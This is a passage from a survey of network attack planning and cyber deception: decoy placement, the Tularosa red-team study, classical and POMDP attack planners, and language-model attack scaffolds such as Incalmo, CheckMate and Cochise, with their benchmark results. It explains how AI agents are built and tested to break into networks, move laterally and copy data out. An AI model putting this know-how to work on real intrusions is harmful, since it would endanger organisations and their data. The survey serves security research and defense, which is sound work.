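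They got a much lower rate, 5.83% on average, with 10 decoys and realistic sign-ins. The sign-ins came from 102 days of records covering 270 users and 338 computers at an anonymous organization, mapped onto a synthetic graph. They placed the decoys using roughly the first ten days of records and tested them on the rest. However, this test allowed decoys on 80% of all nodes, not just on computers, which may explain much of the improvement. The attackers did better during working hours, when more sessions were open, and in the sixth week, when many new user-computer combinations appeared.

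### Time left to respond

*Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (Ngo, Guo and Nguyen, 2024) places decoys to maximize the time between the first decoy alarm and the attacker's arrival at Domain Admins. In Schwartau's terms, the alarm ends the detection time d, and the defenders need the time remaining before the attacker arrives to exceed their reaction time r.

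The attacker in this model sees the decoys and knows when each session will be open. Every route must have a decoy, since defenders get no warning of an attack along a route without one. The attacker then chooses the route and timing that leave the defenders the least time to respond.

Suppose only Route 3 remains in the example, there is a decoy at the backup account S, and the administrator A3 signs in to C3 only on Thursdays. An impatient intruder sets off the alarm at S on Monday and then has to wait three days for A3. An intruder who plans better waits at C2, before the decoy, and goes through S and the remaining steps on Thursday. The defender has to place decoys where they leave enough time to respond even to this second intruder, so they tend to be farther from Domain Admins and closer to ordinary machines.

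Ngo and colleagues gave the defender one and a half times the minimum number of decoys needed to cover every route. On 12 synthetic graphs with real sign-in data, the best plans left the defender an average of 1.7 to 5.3 time units to respond. The researchers took hourly snapshots of the sessions and assumed that each hop takes one unit, so this would be roughly two to five hours.

That assumption favors the defender. A program can use many permissions in seconds, and an attacker with good timing does most of the waiting before the alarm. If the remaining hops took seconds instead of hours, the defender would lose much of the time available to respond.

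### The Tularosa study

The placement models depend on assumptions about how attackers behave around decoys. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes an experiment with more than 130 professional red teamers, the largest of its kind at the time. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyze 123 of the participants in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. The instructions were to find and report valuable targets and workable attacks without endangering later operations. For half the groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans much as real machines did, but every attack on them failed. Half the groups received a warning that the network might contain deception, whether or not it did.

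The table gives averages per participant. The last column shows how many alerts a detection program later produced for the most popular attack, which exploits a well-known Windows flaw, when participants used it against real machines.

| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported | Alerts on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
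| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successes. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give a combined average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, but this doesn't match the figures for each group. Thirteen participants without decoys took valuable files, compared with six who faced them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. According to Ferguson-Walter, every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before successfully attacking a real machine.

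The warning did not help participants avoid the decoys. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, and targeted twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

The warning may also have had some effect where there were no decoys. Warned participants on the network without decoys reported 4.8 successes instead of 8.4, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues don't list this difference among their significant results. The behavior was clearer in an earlier pilot, although it followed only one team of three. Told that a network contained decoys when it had none, the team spent a long time looking for them, confidently labeled some real machines as fake, and never realized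 that there were no decoys.

The study had no live defenders, so it measured how decoys affect an attack when nobody responds to the alarms. Participants faced no consequences for being noisy, and with only a day, they may also have taken more risks than a patient intruder would. The decoys doubled the number of machines to examine, so some of the delay came from having more targets, though decoys in a real network would have the same effect.

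### Decoys against AI agents

A language-model agent plans from what the network returns, so decoys can mislead it even though it doesn't get frustrated. *Perry* (2025) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal data from a network. It succeeded in two of ten runs without decoys, and in none of ten under each of three decoy strategies. If its true success rate was 20%, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so each strategy's result alone is only weak evidence that it prevents theft. The evidence that the decoys distracted the model is stronger, because about 90% of its commands went to them.

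Decoys are better tested against stronger agents, as in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). In that paper, a language model reads a web application's source code and plans where to put decoys in it. An attacker based on Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real application in 26 of 40 runs without decoys and in 5 of 40 with them. ARTEX, an attack framework that intruders have used in real break-ins, succeeded in 20 of 40 runs without decoys and in none of the 31 valid runs with them. In another set, it succeeded in 15 of 20 runs without decoys and in none of 20 with them.

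The data are consistent with ARTEX having a success rate of up to 11.6% against decoys on tasks it had completed without them. A more elaborate defense, which also moved confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application, did not do significantly better than fixed decoys alone.

The decoys also caused errors in ARTEX's reports. In 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, it reported a planted secret as genuine. In five runs, it correctly labeled one item as a decoy but accepted another as genuine.

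*AgentTrap* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. It tested eight public attack agents, each with two language models, on a web application with a known type of flaw. A defense that adapts its false responses to the agent's actions reduced the success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, so the agents still usually reached the real target. Fixed decoys made the agents take longer and process more text, which costs money.

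The results probably differ so much because the attackers, applications and decoys all differ. They don't establish a general success rate for decoys against AI agents, or show whether the decoys would still work after an agent's developers had trained it against them. All these figures also compare using decoys with having no defense. *Optional Traps* (2026) examines the stricter question of how much decoys add once an organization has done the ordinary hardening.

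Designers are also trying to keep agents occupied for longer. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a false environment that grows during the attack, as a language model generates new decoys when needed along the path the agent explores.

### Testing for decoys

A better planner could treat every attractive step as a possible decoy and test it before relying on it. The usual reply is that testing takes time and creates signals defenders can detect. Suppose half the machines in a network are decoys, as in Tularosa, and an attacker who can't tell them from real machines tries three at random. The chance of avoiding every decoy is about 0.5³, or 12.5%. If only 5% are decoys, the chance rises to about 86%, so an organization with few decoys needs to place them where attackers are likely to go.

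The last phase of the pilot supports the reply. The team received the decoy system's user guide and learned what set off its alarms. They then avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods. Ferguson-Walter considers this a gain for the defenders because it gives them more time to find the intruder.

But the reply holds only if the attacker must touch a decoy to identify it. Decoys barely hinder a planner that can identify them from information it already has, like the competent attacker in the placement model. The Tularosa participants knew that decoys might exist but not where they were, so their results are weak evidence about such a planner.

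The reply also depends on somebody reacting to the decoys' alarms. If nobody does, decoys only delay a persistent program such as the attacker in Polad and colleagues' model. An organization that can't answer alarms at night should close a route rather than put a decoy on it, if it can do without the permission that makes the route possible.

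## Automated attack planning before language models

In the models of edge blocking and decoys, the attacker only chooses a route. A penetration tester also has to decide which of several hundred attack programs to run, in what order, and whether to scan a machine first. Since 2010, commercial software has made some of these decisions with AI planning, a family of methods for finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

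### Core Security's planner

Core Security sells Core Impact, a tool for launching real attacks in penetration tests. In March 2010 it contained about 700 attack programs, each written for a particular flaw, and choosing among them took expertise. In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) describe how they connected the tool to planning software, which works out the attack for Core Impact to carry out.

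Classical planning represents an attack as a set of starting facts, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold afterward. The starting facts cover which machines share a network and what operating system and services each one runs. The goal is usually control of a particular machine.

A typical action is an attack from host S on a service of host T. Its preconditions are that the attacker controls S, S can connect to the service, and T runs the right service on the right version of Windows. Afterward the attacker controls T, and the attack program's average running time is added to the total time, which the planner tries to keep low. An attack program that works on several operating systems becomes several actions, so the nearly 300 programs that work across a network become about 1,800 actions.

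The full attack graph for such a problem could be very large, but a planner builds only the parts it searches. Metric-FF, one of the two planners in the tests, guides its search by estimating how far each state is from the goal. It makes each estimate by solving an easier problem in which, as in MulVAL, the attacker never loses anything it has gained. The other planner, SGPlan, also splits the goal into parts and solves them separately.

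| Test | Network | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Many machines | 480 machines, one intermediate machine on the route | 25 seconds, under 4 GB of memory |
| Long route | 120 machines, 20 intermediate machines on the route | Plan of over 60 actions; time grew slowly with length |
| More attack programs | 200 machines, 1,440 actions instead of 720 | 2.2 times the running time |
| Many targets | 200 machines, half of them targets | Under 6 seconds |

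These were simulated networks with four types of machine, and no test combined hundreds of machines with a long route. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues also carried out plans on test networks, but they don't report how many worked. The times show that an ordinary 2010 computer could find routes quickly once it had the facts about the network.

Hoffmann (2015), who wrote Metric-FF and advised Core Security, explains in *Simulated Penetration Testing* why the problem is so manageable. In the company's model, connections and software never change during the attack, so each action only extends the attacker's control from one machine to another. With a single target, the best plan is a shortest path, as in BloodHound. The planner's practical advantages were that the company could use existing software, set several targets at once and add more complicated actions later.

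### Which attack to try first

Even well-tested attack programs sometimes fail, so *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) gives each action a probability of success as well as a cost.

Suppose either of two attack programs would give control of a server. A takes 10 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.6. B takes 4 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of A. The attacker runs one and, if it fails, runs the other. The expected times are:

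- B first: 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 minutes
- A first: 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.6 minutes

B is the better first attempt, although A is more likely to work. The overall chance of success is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 in either order.

With costs t and probabilities p, starting with B is cheaper when

t_B + (1 − p_B) · t_A < t_A + (1 − p_A) · t_B

Subtracting t_A + t_B from both sides leaves −p_B · t_A < −p_A · t_B, which is the same as

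t_B / p_B < t_A / p_A

So the attacker should start with the attempt that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability, which is 8 for B and about 16.7 for A. The rule also holds for longer lists. Swapping two adjacent attempts doesn't change the expected cost of any other attempt, so swapping two that are out of order lowers the total.

Some steps must all succeed, such as finding a service and then breaking into it. If such steps can be taken in any order, starting with the lowest t / (1 − p) minimizes the expected time, because an attempt that is going to fail tends to fail sooner. Sarraute and colleagues use the two rules to reduce all the direct ways of getting from one machine to another to a single time and probability. A modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm then looks for a route across the network. The method handled up to 1,000 machines, with a running time that grew with the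 square of their number, but the route it finds is only approximately the best.

Core Security had good data for this because it ran all of its attack programs every night against a laboratory of more than 748 virtual machines. The planner can also weight actions by something other than time, such as the number of alerts they set off. An attacker who knows of an unreported flaw can give it a high weight, so that the planner uses it only after attacks with lower weights have failed.

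The rule suits an attacker who can keep going until something works. An attacker with only 10 minutes could run A or B but not both, and A would be better. Hoffmann suggests giving each type of attacker a budget and computing the best chance of reaching the goal within it. The problem also gets much harder if the time an attempt takes depends on where the previous one ended. *Path Planning for Minimizing the Expected Cost until Success* (2018) proves that the general version, for a robot searching a graph, is NP-hard.

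### Policies and repeated attempts

A policy specifies an action for every state that might arise, so unlike a fixed plan, it covers unexpected results. Planners usually find a policy by modelling the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each such transition. The model assumes that the attacker always knows the current state and that the probabilities depend only on that state and the chosen action. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, already treated attack graphs as MDPs to compute an intruder's chance of success.

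*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) gives the example of an attack that succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the target with probability 0.01. Finding the policy with the highest chance of success is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time grows exponentially in the worst case. The paper's method instead finds the single sequence of actions most likely to succeed. This underestimates the chance of success for an attacker who adapts to failures. In the example with A and B, the best single sequence is A alone, which succeeds with probability 0.6, while an attacker who can fall back on B succeeds with probability 0.8.

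An MDP can also overstate the attacker's chances. If a failed attack leaves the state unchanged, the policy can keep repeating it, and in the model it will almost certainly succeed eventually. Most real attacks that fail do so because the target doesn't have the required configuration, and retrying doesn't change that. Hoffmann therefore allows each attack program only one attempt per target. Likewise, the earlier estimate for an attacker who retries the seven-hop path holds only if failures come from bad luck, such as an administrator not being signed in that day, rather than from a machine's settings.

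### When to scan and when to attack

Core Security's planner needed to know what software each machine ran, so the company's tool scanned the network extensively and then planned for the configuration that seemed most likely. The scans took time and created traffic, and their results still contained some errors.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2012), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, treat scanning as part of the attack. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the attacker cannot see the current state. A POMDP extends an MDP with a set of observations, the probability of each observation after each action, and an initial belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. The attacker updates the belief after each observation and uses a policy to choose the next action based on it.

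In their example, a machine may run two programs, P and Q. Each program may be absent, present without a flaw, or present with one, and a protective setting in the operating system may be on or off. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states, and two more represent success and giving up. The attacker can scan for either program, attack either program, or give up. Both attacks fail if the protective setting is on. Taking control of the machine earns a reward of 100, and each scan or attack subtracts 10.

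At the last test, 30 days earlier, the setting was off and both programs had flaws. Any of these may have changed since then, and the attacker now puts the probability that the setting is on at more than 70%. After a scan has found P, an attack on Q has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10. But if the attacker tries P first and fails, the protective setting is the likely reason, and the chance of success against Q drops to about 5%. The attack on Q would then lose 5 on average, so the attacker should look for an attack that the setting doesn't block. The cost-probability rule doesn't account for this because it treats the two attacks as independent.

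A scan is worthwhile only if its result could change the attacker's next action. Suppose a machine runs one of five software versions, each version needs its own attack, and the right attack always works. Every scan or attack takes 10 units of effort. If the versions are equally likely, guessing takes three attacks on average, or 30 units, while a scan followed by the right attack takes 20. An attacker who is 90% sure of one version should attack at once and scan only after a failure, which takes 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 units on average.

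### Splitting up the network

The number of states in a POMDP grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine has 18 possible configurations, ten machines have 18¹⁰ (about 3.6 trillion) combinations, and a belief state must assign a probability to each one.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann therefore use POMDPs only for attacks on single machines and combine the results. Their program divides the network into groups of subnetworks, each reachable only through one particular subnetwork. It starts with the groups farthest from the attacker and works back toward the attacker, adding the value of everything beyond a subnetwork to the reward for breaking into it. It compares the possible routes within each group and chooses which machine to attack first in each subnetwork, since control of that machine gives access to its neighbors without a firewall in between.

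This method could be compared with a POMDP of the whole network only on networks of up to six machines. The attacks it found were 1.96% worse on average and 14.1% worse at most. The average loss rose to 4.37% at six machines, so it may be larger at 100, where no comparison is possible. With about 100 machines and 100 attack programs, the method took less than 37 seconds. It had not yet been tested against the alternative of scanning everything and planning for the most likely configuration.

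The attacker in this model still starts out knowing the network's structure and firewall rules, and is uncertain only about the software on each machine. This assumption is reasonable for a company testing its own network, since the structure and rules seldom change, but an outsider would have to discover them too.

### The range of models

Hoffmann's survey classifies the models by what the attacker is uncertain about and how actions affect one another. The table also classifies BloodHound and MulVAL by these criteria.

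| Attacker's uncertainty | Each action takes control of one machine from another | Actions need several facts, and the attacker never loses ground | Actions can also undo earlier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest path (Core Security, BloodHound) | Monotonic attack graph (MulVAL) | General classical planning |
| Whether an action will succeed | Route-finding where any link may turn out to be blocked | MDP in which gains are permanent | General MDP |
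| The state of the network | The same, with scans that reveal which links may be blocked | POMDP in which gains are permanent | General POMDP (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann) |

Moving down or to the right generally makes a model more realistic and harder to solve. It also requires more data. Hoffmann regards the initial belief as an open problem, because it should represent what real intruders know before they start.

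None of these models includes an active defender. Hoffmann leaves defenders out partly for simplicity and partly because he considers an intrusion more or less over once somebody notices it. That seems too optimistic about how quickly defenders react. Because the models omit defenders, the planners' results apply to fixed controls.

### Learning from simulated attacks

A planner needs someone to supply the preconditions and effects of every action. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions and gradually learns from the rewards which ones work best in each state. This may take thousands of failed attacks, so researchers usually train the program in a simulator.

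*Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a simulator called NASim, which models the attack as a Markov decision process (MDP) with a known network configuration. The reinforcement learning programs found good routes through small simulated networks, but the methods were impractical for large ones. Microsoft released a similar simulator, CyberBattleSim, in 2021. It covers lateral movement after a first break-in and runs no real attack code.

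A high score in a simulator may not predict performance elsewhere. A program trained and tested on the same network can memorize, for example, that the database is behind the seventh machine. Given the same facts, Core Security's planner would find that route without any training, and it could do the same for a different network.

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý designed NASimEmu (2023) to test whether learned behavior carries over. It pairs the simulator with virtual machines that a program can attack through the same interface. A program trained in the simulator could also operate on the virtual machines, and programs trained on varied networks could handle networks with a different structure. These results are encouraging, but a small laboratory network is much simpler than a working company's.

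Later work has made the simulated task harder. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) evaluates programs that see only part of the network and so must keep track of what they have found. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers and includes, for comparison, a classical planner and a reinforcement-learning program that don't use a language model. It lists the reinforcement-learning program's test environment as a simulated laboratory.

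Planners have had limited testing on real networks. *HARMer* (2020) notes that researchers had used only a few of the complex planning methods to drive an automated attacker and had studied the others in isolation. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024) criticizes many planning models because their actions are too abstract or too few to represent real attacks. Writing detailed actions by hand is slow, so *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to generate them in the standard planning language.

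### Caldera

MITRE, a nonprofit organization that runs research centers for the US government, developed Caldera to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* describes the framework behind Caldera, in which an automated planner moves through the network to find weaknesses and train defenders.

Caldera is free software that runs attack techniques chosen by an operator from its library. Each technique lists the facts it requires, such as a stolen credential or the name of another machine, and Caldera can run it once earlier steps have supplied them. Caldera therefore doesn't require a complete map of the network at the start, but it can only use techniques that somebody has added to the library. Researchers have since used it as a baseline for language-model agents.

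### What knowledge of the layout is worth

In *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017) object that real attackers have only partial information, so classical planning represents them poorly. A plan made with full knowledge may take much less effort than the attack an outsider would have to carry out. The objection doesn't apply to an attacker who has obtained the organization's inventory and firewall rules, for whom the lower estimate is realistic.

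In the example with five software versions, an attacker who already knows the version needs 10 units of effort. One who doesn't needs 20 with a scan, or 30 by guessing. Knowing the version helps the attacker who was already 90% sure much less, since it reduces the effort only from 12 to 10. A company that installs the same software everywhere therefore gains little by keeping its inventory secret, because an intruder who has seen one machine can guess the rest.

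If nobody is watching, the knowledge mostly saves time. An attacker without it can usually scan or guess and still take the same route. But failed guesses sometimes have lasting effects. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) mentions locked accounts and crashed servers, either of which can close a route and make the planner's facts out of date.

Knowing the network helps an attacker more when defenders respond to alarms. Suppose the attacker has to take over ten such machines in a row, the five versions are equally likely on each, and every scan or attack has a 5% chance of detection. An attacker who guesses has about a 78% chance of being detected. Scanning each machine first lowers this to 64%, and knowing all the versions in advance lowers it to 40%. Secrecy about the layout is therefore most useful to a defender who also watches for scans and failed attacks.

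## Incalmo: a language model planning with an attack graph

Core Security's planner needed a description of the network and of every possible action before it could start. A language model can start with much less, because it can interpret scan results and error messages and already has general knowledge of how attacks work. It acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. Singer, Lucas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic (*Incalmo*, 2025) tested language models as attackers on networks of several dozen machines. The models nearly always failed with existing scaffolds. They usually reached something valuable with the researchers' new scaffold, Incalmo, which combines the model with an attack graph.

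### Forty test networks

The test set, MHBench, consists of 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. Singer and colleagues designed ten by hand. One copies the network of Equifax, a credit bureau whose customer data intruders stole in 2017, and others have simple shapes such as a star or a chain. A program generated the other 30, each with two to four subnetworks. It chose some of the inner machines as targets and put a known flaw or a carelessly stored password at each step of a route to each target. A second program checked that every target had a working route.

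Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell, the best of the earlier systems, five times on each network, with a 75-minute limit per run. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4. A critical asset is a target machine or a set of sensitive data.

| Result over five runs | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset in at least one run | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
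| At least one critical asset in every run | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the assets, all runs combined | 21 | 0 |
| All of the assets, all runs combined | 9 | 0 |

The standard in the first row is lenient, because an attacker with a 20% chance of success per run would meet it on about two networks in three. The 28 networks where Incalmo succeeded every time are better evidence of reliability. Its successful runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

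### How the earlier systems failed

Singer and colleagues had first tried several existing systems on the ten hand-designed networks. In PentestGPT, a model proposes commands and a person types them in. CAI is an open-source agent that runs its own commands. ExpertPromptShell gives a model a command line and instructions written with a security expert. They also tried Caldera, which uses no language model. Only ExpertPromptShell took any critical data, and it got part of it in two of the ten networks.

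To find out why, the researchers wrote a reference solution for each network and compared the systems' logs with it. In the two networks where ExpertPromptShell had done best, 47–90% of its commands were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. For example, it guessed passwords or attacked services that had no usable flaw. PentestGPT often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine, and Caldera frequently attacked that machine.

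These are mostly failures of route-finding, but the percentages probably overstate them. The people who wrote the reference solutions knew the layout, and most of these networks have only one successful route. An intruder who doesn't know the layout has to try some actions that turn out to be useless, so part of the 47–90% is ordinary exploration.

Other failures were in execution. ExpertPromptShell carried out 6–41% of steps incorrectly, though Singer and colleagues describe this figure once as a share of the relevant steps and once as a share of all steps. In one run, Sonnet 4 targeted the right vulnerability in a web server, but the exploit it wrote didn't work. An error like this can look like a failure to find a route, because an agent that fails to compromise a machine can't use it to explore the network behind it.

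Even when ExpertPromptShell took over a machine, its control was unreliable. It often repeated the original attack to run each new command instead of installing a program to keep the connection open, and this approach failed more often as the route grew longer. Sometimes it relied on remote logins, which were enough in one of the chain-shaped networks but failed elsewhere because of common firewall settings.

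The last problem was that these systems added the output of every command to the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. In one run of 108 commands, a single command added over 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this clutter made it harder for the models to keep to a plan, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### What the model does and what the programs do

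In Incalmo, the language model plans with five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. It writes its instructions as short programs, so one instruction can cover every machine in a group. The model doesn't write the attacks themselves.

Fixed programs turn each task into commands. If the model chooses to take over a server, one program looks up the server's known flaws, finds a matching attack in a library and runs it. Another keeps a connection open to each captured machine, so each machine has to be captured only once.

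A database stores what the attacker has learned about hosts, services, flaws and credentials. The model queries the database when it needs information, so a password found early in the run doesn't get lost among thousands of lines of later output.

A separate service searches the information stored so far for attack paths by brute force, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks with hundreds of nodes. MulVAL and BloodHound start from a description of the whole network, whereas Incalmo's graph starts nearly empty and grows with every scan and captured machine. When the search finds nothing, the model has to decide where to look next.

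### The Equifax run

The Equifax copy has two web servers that the attacker can reach from outside and 48 databases behind them. Sonnet 4 started with a scan, which found the web servers and a serious flaw in their software. The model chose one of the servers and Incalmo took control of it, but that server gave no access to the rest of the network.

The model then chose the other web server. A search of that machine found login details for the databases, stored as plain text, and Incalmo used them to take over the databases. To get the data out, it found a route back through a web server, copied the files there and downloaded them. It repeated this for all 48 databases, which took 54 minutes in total.

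Incalmo chose the wrong server first and broke into it unnecessarily. An attacker with a complete map would have gone straight to the second server. The two servers presumably looked much the same from outside, so a better search of the information available at that point would not have helped.

### Which parts mattered

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo and repeated the tests on the ten hand-designed networks with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

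| Version | Networks where it took at least one critical asset |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Model can't query the database or the path search | 1 to 5 fewer |
| Model can't use the five high-level tasks | 0 |

In the version without the high-level tasks, the model could choose from 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running one particular attack. These were much the same actions that the fixed programs use, and the model could still query the database and the path search. Yet no model succeeded in any network. The models had working attacks available but evidently couldn't combine the small actions into a complete intrusion.

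The attack graph's contribution is less clear, because the second version removed the model's access to the database and the path search together. The fixed programs still used both. The result shows that the two services together help the model plan, but not how much the path search contributes.

The size of the model mattered less than the scaffold. Smaller models using Incalmo succeeded in 9 of the 10 networks, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell succeeded in 2. The smaller models could be wasteful, though. In one run, Claude Haiku 3.5 spent an extra 35 minutes infecting all 15 outer web servers a second time, but it still got data from some of the databases.

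In another experiment on three networks, language-model agents replaced the fixed programs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in all three networks when it did both the planning and all five kinds of task, but succeeded in all three when it took over only lateral movement and fixed programs did the rest. Each agent had at most ten exchanges per task, so a higher limit might have improved the results.

### What Incalmo missed and what the test left out

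The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans from the inside as well as from the outside. The model did not seem to infer that a scan from a captured machine could find hosts invisible from the internet. Those hosts never entered the graph, so the path search couldn't find a route through them.

In other runs the graph contained further paths, but the model never queried for them. Sometimes it took one critical asset and stopped. This partly explains why Incalmo took every asset in only 9 networks. BloodHound or MulVAL would have found any path already in the data, so a scaffold that ran the search after every discovery might do better.

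Singer and colleagues limited the study to known vulnerabilities. Anthropic, describing an earlier version of the study with only the ten hand-designed networks, adds that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. Incalmo therefore had an advantage over ExpertPromptShell, which had to write attacks already in Incalmo's library.

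The networks also had no defenders who could detect or block an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) later added AI defenders to two MHBench networks. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6 in the CAI scaffold, looked for a hidden marker on each host. Without defenders, it found all 6 markers in the smaller network and 20 of 30 in the larger one. With a defender on every host, or one defender controlling all the hosts, it found none in an hour.

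The defenders achieved much of this by blocking incoming connections. In the larger network this made every server unreachable, so a real company's customers might have lost access too. A single defender at a supposed choke point was much less effective. In the smaller network it secured one of two web servers, but the attacker used the same flaw on the other and still found 4 of the 6 markers.

### CheckMate: a classical planner with a language model

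In Incalmo, the model plans the attack and fixed programs carry it out. CheckMate, the system described in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), nearly reverses this division. It uses a classical planner to keep track of the attack and a language model to carry out the steps.

Each action has preconditions and effects, as in Core Security's planner, but the effects of a scan or an attack may be unknown until it finishes. CheckMate therefore plans in a loop. If the known facts allow a route to the goal, it follows that route. Otherwise the planner lists every action currently possible, and the model picks one and runs it. The model or a fixed rule then translates the output into new facts. For example, once a scan has identified a web application, all the stored attacks on that application become available.

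Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 120 applications with known flaws. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. CheckMate gained user-level control in 88% of its attempts and improved on Claude Code's success rate by over 20%. On 20 tasks that both could complete, it took an average of 7.75 minutes and cost $0.68, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost.

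CheckMate was also more consistent than Claude Code, which failed at least one of three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks. Claude Code sometimes abandoned a promising attack halfway and started on something unrelated, or scanned a machine thoroughly in one run and superficially in the next. CheckMate's planner prevents much of this by recording what the attacker has tried and what remains possible.

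The planner can still miss a route if the model misreads a scan. Each target was a single application, so the test involved little lateral movement and doesn't show how well CheckMate would do on MHBench.

### Search errors on longer routes

The Incalmo experiments suggest that taking execution away from the model makes a large difference. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 failed runs by five other systems, including PentestGPT. In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, got a command wrong, or misread the output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but searched badly. It forgot credentials it had found, committed to one route too early, kept exploring without ever attacking, or failed to connect the stages of an attack.

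The share of failures that better tools would have fixed depended on the length of the route. It was 68% on web puzzles that usually take one to three steps, but 21% on GOAD, a test network for Active Directory attacks in which routes take five to ten steps. On a long route, the agent therefore needs a way to keep track of the search as well as working tools.

Deng and colleagues' system, PentestGPT v2, estimates how difficult each possible route is based on how many steps are probably left, how strong the evidence is, how much of the context the route would use, and how often similar attempts have worked. It abandons routes that look hopeless. It compromised 4 of GOAD's 5 hosts, compared with at most 2 for earlier systems.

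### Cochise on an Active Directory network

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) got further on GOAD with a much simpler scaffold. It has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in the core of Incalmo, and no attack graph service or library of fixed attack programs. One part plans and keeps a written list of tasks. Another carries out a single task, reports back and is then replaced by a fresh copy, which keeps the details of one task from cluttering the next.

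The attacker starts with control of one machine inside the network, which has five Windows servers and three domains. Happe and Cito ran Cochise five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs. Opus compromised more than twice as many accounts per hour as Gemini, but it cost $0.74 per account, compared with $0.11 for Gemini.

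Happe and Cito compare GOAD to a badly maintained network in a small or medium-sized company. GOAD's machines are not divided into segments, so an attacker doesn't need the repeated scanning from new positions that Incalmo failed at. The results show that a capable model with a simple planning procedure can find its way through several domains, but they are weak evidence about hardened or segmented networks.

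### Do newer models still need a scaffold?

Newer models need less help with execution, but the evidence so far suggests they still benefit from a scaffold on larger networks. Anthropic later tested two of its models on the Equifax copy, giving them only a command line and standard security tools. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the web servers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized the flaw, wrote a working attack and got data out in two of five trials. But without Incalmo's tools, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the wider test.

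Opus 4.6, a newer model, did better in the general-purpose CAI scaffold. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it found 67 of 164 markers in eight MHBench networks, with an hour for each network. It found every marker in four small and medium-sized networks, but only 8 of 25 in the large star-shaped one. These figures can't be compared directly with Incalmo's, because the networks and the scoring differ. MHBench is also public, and Singer and colleagues warned that developers might include it in their models' training data.

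*RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 287 attack chains, placing each chain in networks of about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. Even when the models knew the targets' services and flaws, their success rates were about 10 percentage points lower in the largest networks than in the smallest. All four did substantially worse without that information, so it is still valuable to a model that can carry out attacks by itself.

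The choice of scaffold may matter less as models improve. On 104 web puzzles, Deng and colleagues found that five systems had success rates from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. They emphasize that the relative gap between the best and worst systems fell by about half, but the gap in percentage points fell only from 12 to 9. Switching to GPT-5 also improved each of the five systems by less than Deng and colleagues' new scaffold improved on the best earlier system.

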